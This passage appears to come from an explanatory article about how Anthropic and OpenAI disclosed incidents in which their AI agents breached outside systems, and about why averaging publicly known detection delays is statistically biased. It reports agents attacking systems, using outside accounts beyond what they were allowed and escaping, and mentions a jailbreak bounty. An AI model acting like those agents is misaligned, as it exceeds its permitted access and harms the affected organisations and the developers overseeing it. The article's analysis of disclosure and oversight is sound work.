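Anthropic told the victims it reached about its July findings, published an account within a week and urged other developers to search their own logs. Those victims hadn't noticed the breaches, so Anthropic could probably have kept the findings quiet for a while. It later published a correction that made its models look worse. OpenAI listed the warnings it had failed to act on and let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research assess its agents' behavior.

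The disclosures also led to others. OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic's first search, and Anthropic found the January breach while preparing for METR's review. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might still not know about any of its four incidents.

Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that companies' later changes to their reports aren't evidence that public reporting failed. OpenAI, for example, later added that its agents had used four accounts on outside services. He thinks changing the reports silently would have been the failure, whereas a dated correction preserves a record of what a company knew and when.

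Openness played a smaller part in other disclosures. OpenAI couldn't have kept the Hugging Face breach secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it, though OpenAI did choose to identify itself. Reporters helped bring the September cases to light. In early November, five unnamed people told Reuters that staff had warned OpenAI's executives and board for years about weak internal security, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The warnings concerned, among other things, employees' broad access to internal documents and poor checks on some software tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

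A company can also be open about one kind of failure and secretive about another. Anthropic published a transcript of Mythos 5's attack, but participants in its private jailbreak bounty still can't publish their findings without the company's consent.

METR's investigation may provide a more independent account. Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with the option of an extension. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it was about how AI speeds up the company's research and was separate from the investigation of the breaches, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

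### Why the delays can't be averaged

The average delay in these cases could be a badly wrong estimate of how long an AI developer typically takes to discover a breach, because the list contains only breaches that somebody found and made public.

Suppose two breaches happen on the first day of every month. One is discovered after a month and the other after ten, so the true average delay is 5.5 months. On 31 December, someone lists the year's known breaches. The list contains 11 of the quick discoveries but only two of the slow ones, from January and February. The average delay on the list is about 2.4 months, less than half the true figure, because most of the slow cases haven't been discovered yet. Breaches that nobody ever discovers are not counted in the average at all.

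Public cases can also make detection look slower than it is, because they may leave out many of the fastest discoveries. A developer that spots an escaped agent within an hour and shuts it down before it does any harm may never publish anything.

Publication dates are also a misleading measure of trends. Anthropic's four incidents happened between January and July, but the public learned about all of them between 30 July and 9 September. A chart based on publication dates would show a wave of breaches in late summer, when the actual increase was in searching for them.

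The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. The September cases added examples, but they came largely from developers that had started looking for such breaches. A developer that has disclosed none may have better controls or may not have searched its logs.

A review that finds no incidents may not be reassuring if it covered few runs. Suppose a smaller developer has the same rate of incidents as Anthropic found in July, three in 141,006 runs, and carefully reviews 10,000 of its own runs. If incidents are independent, it has about an 81% chance of finding none.
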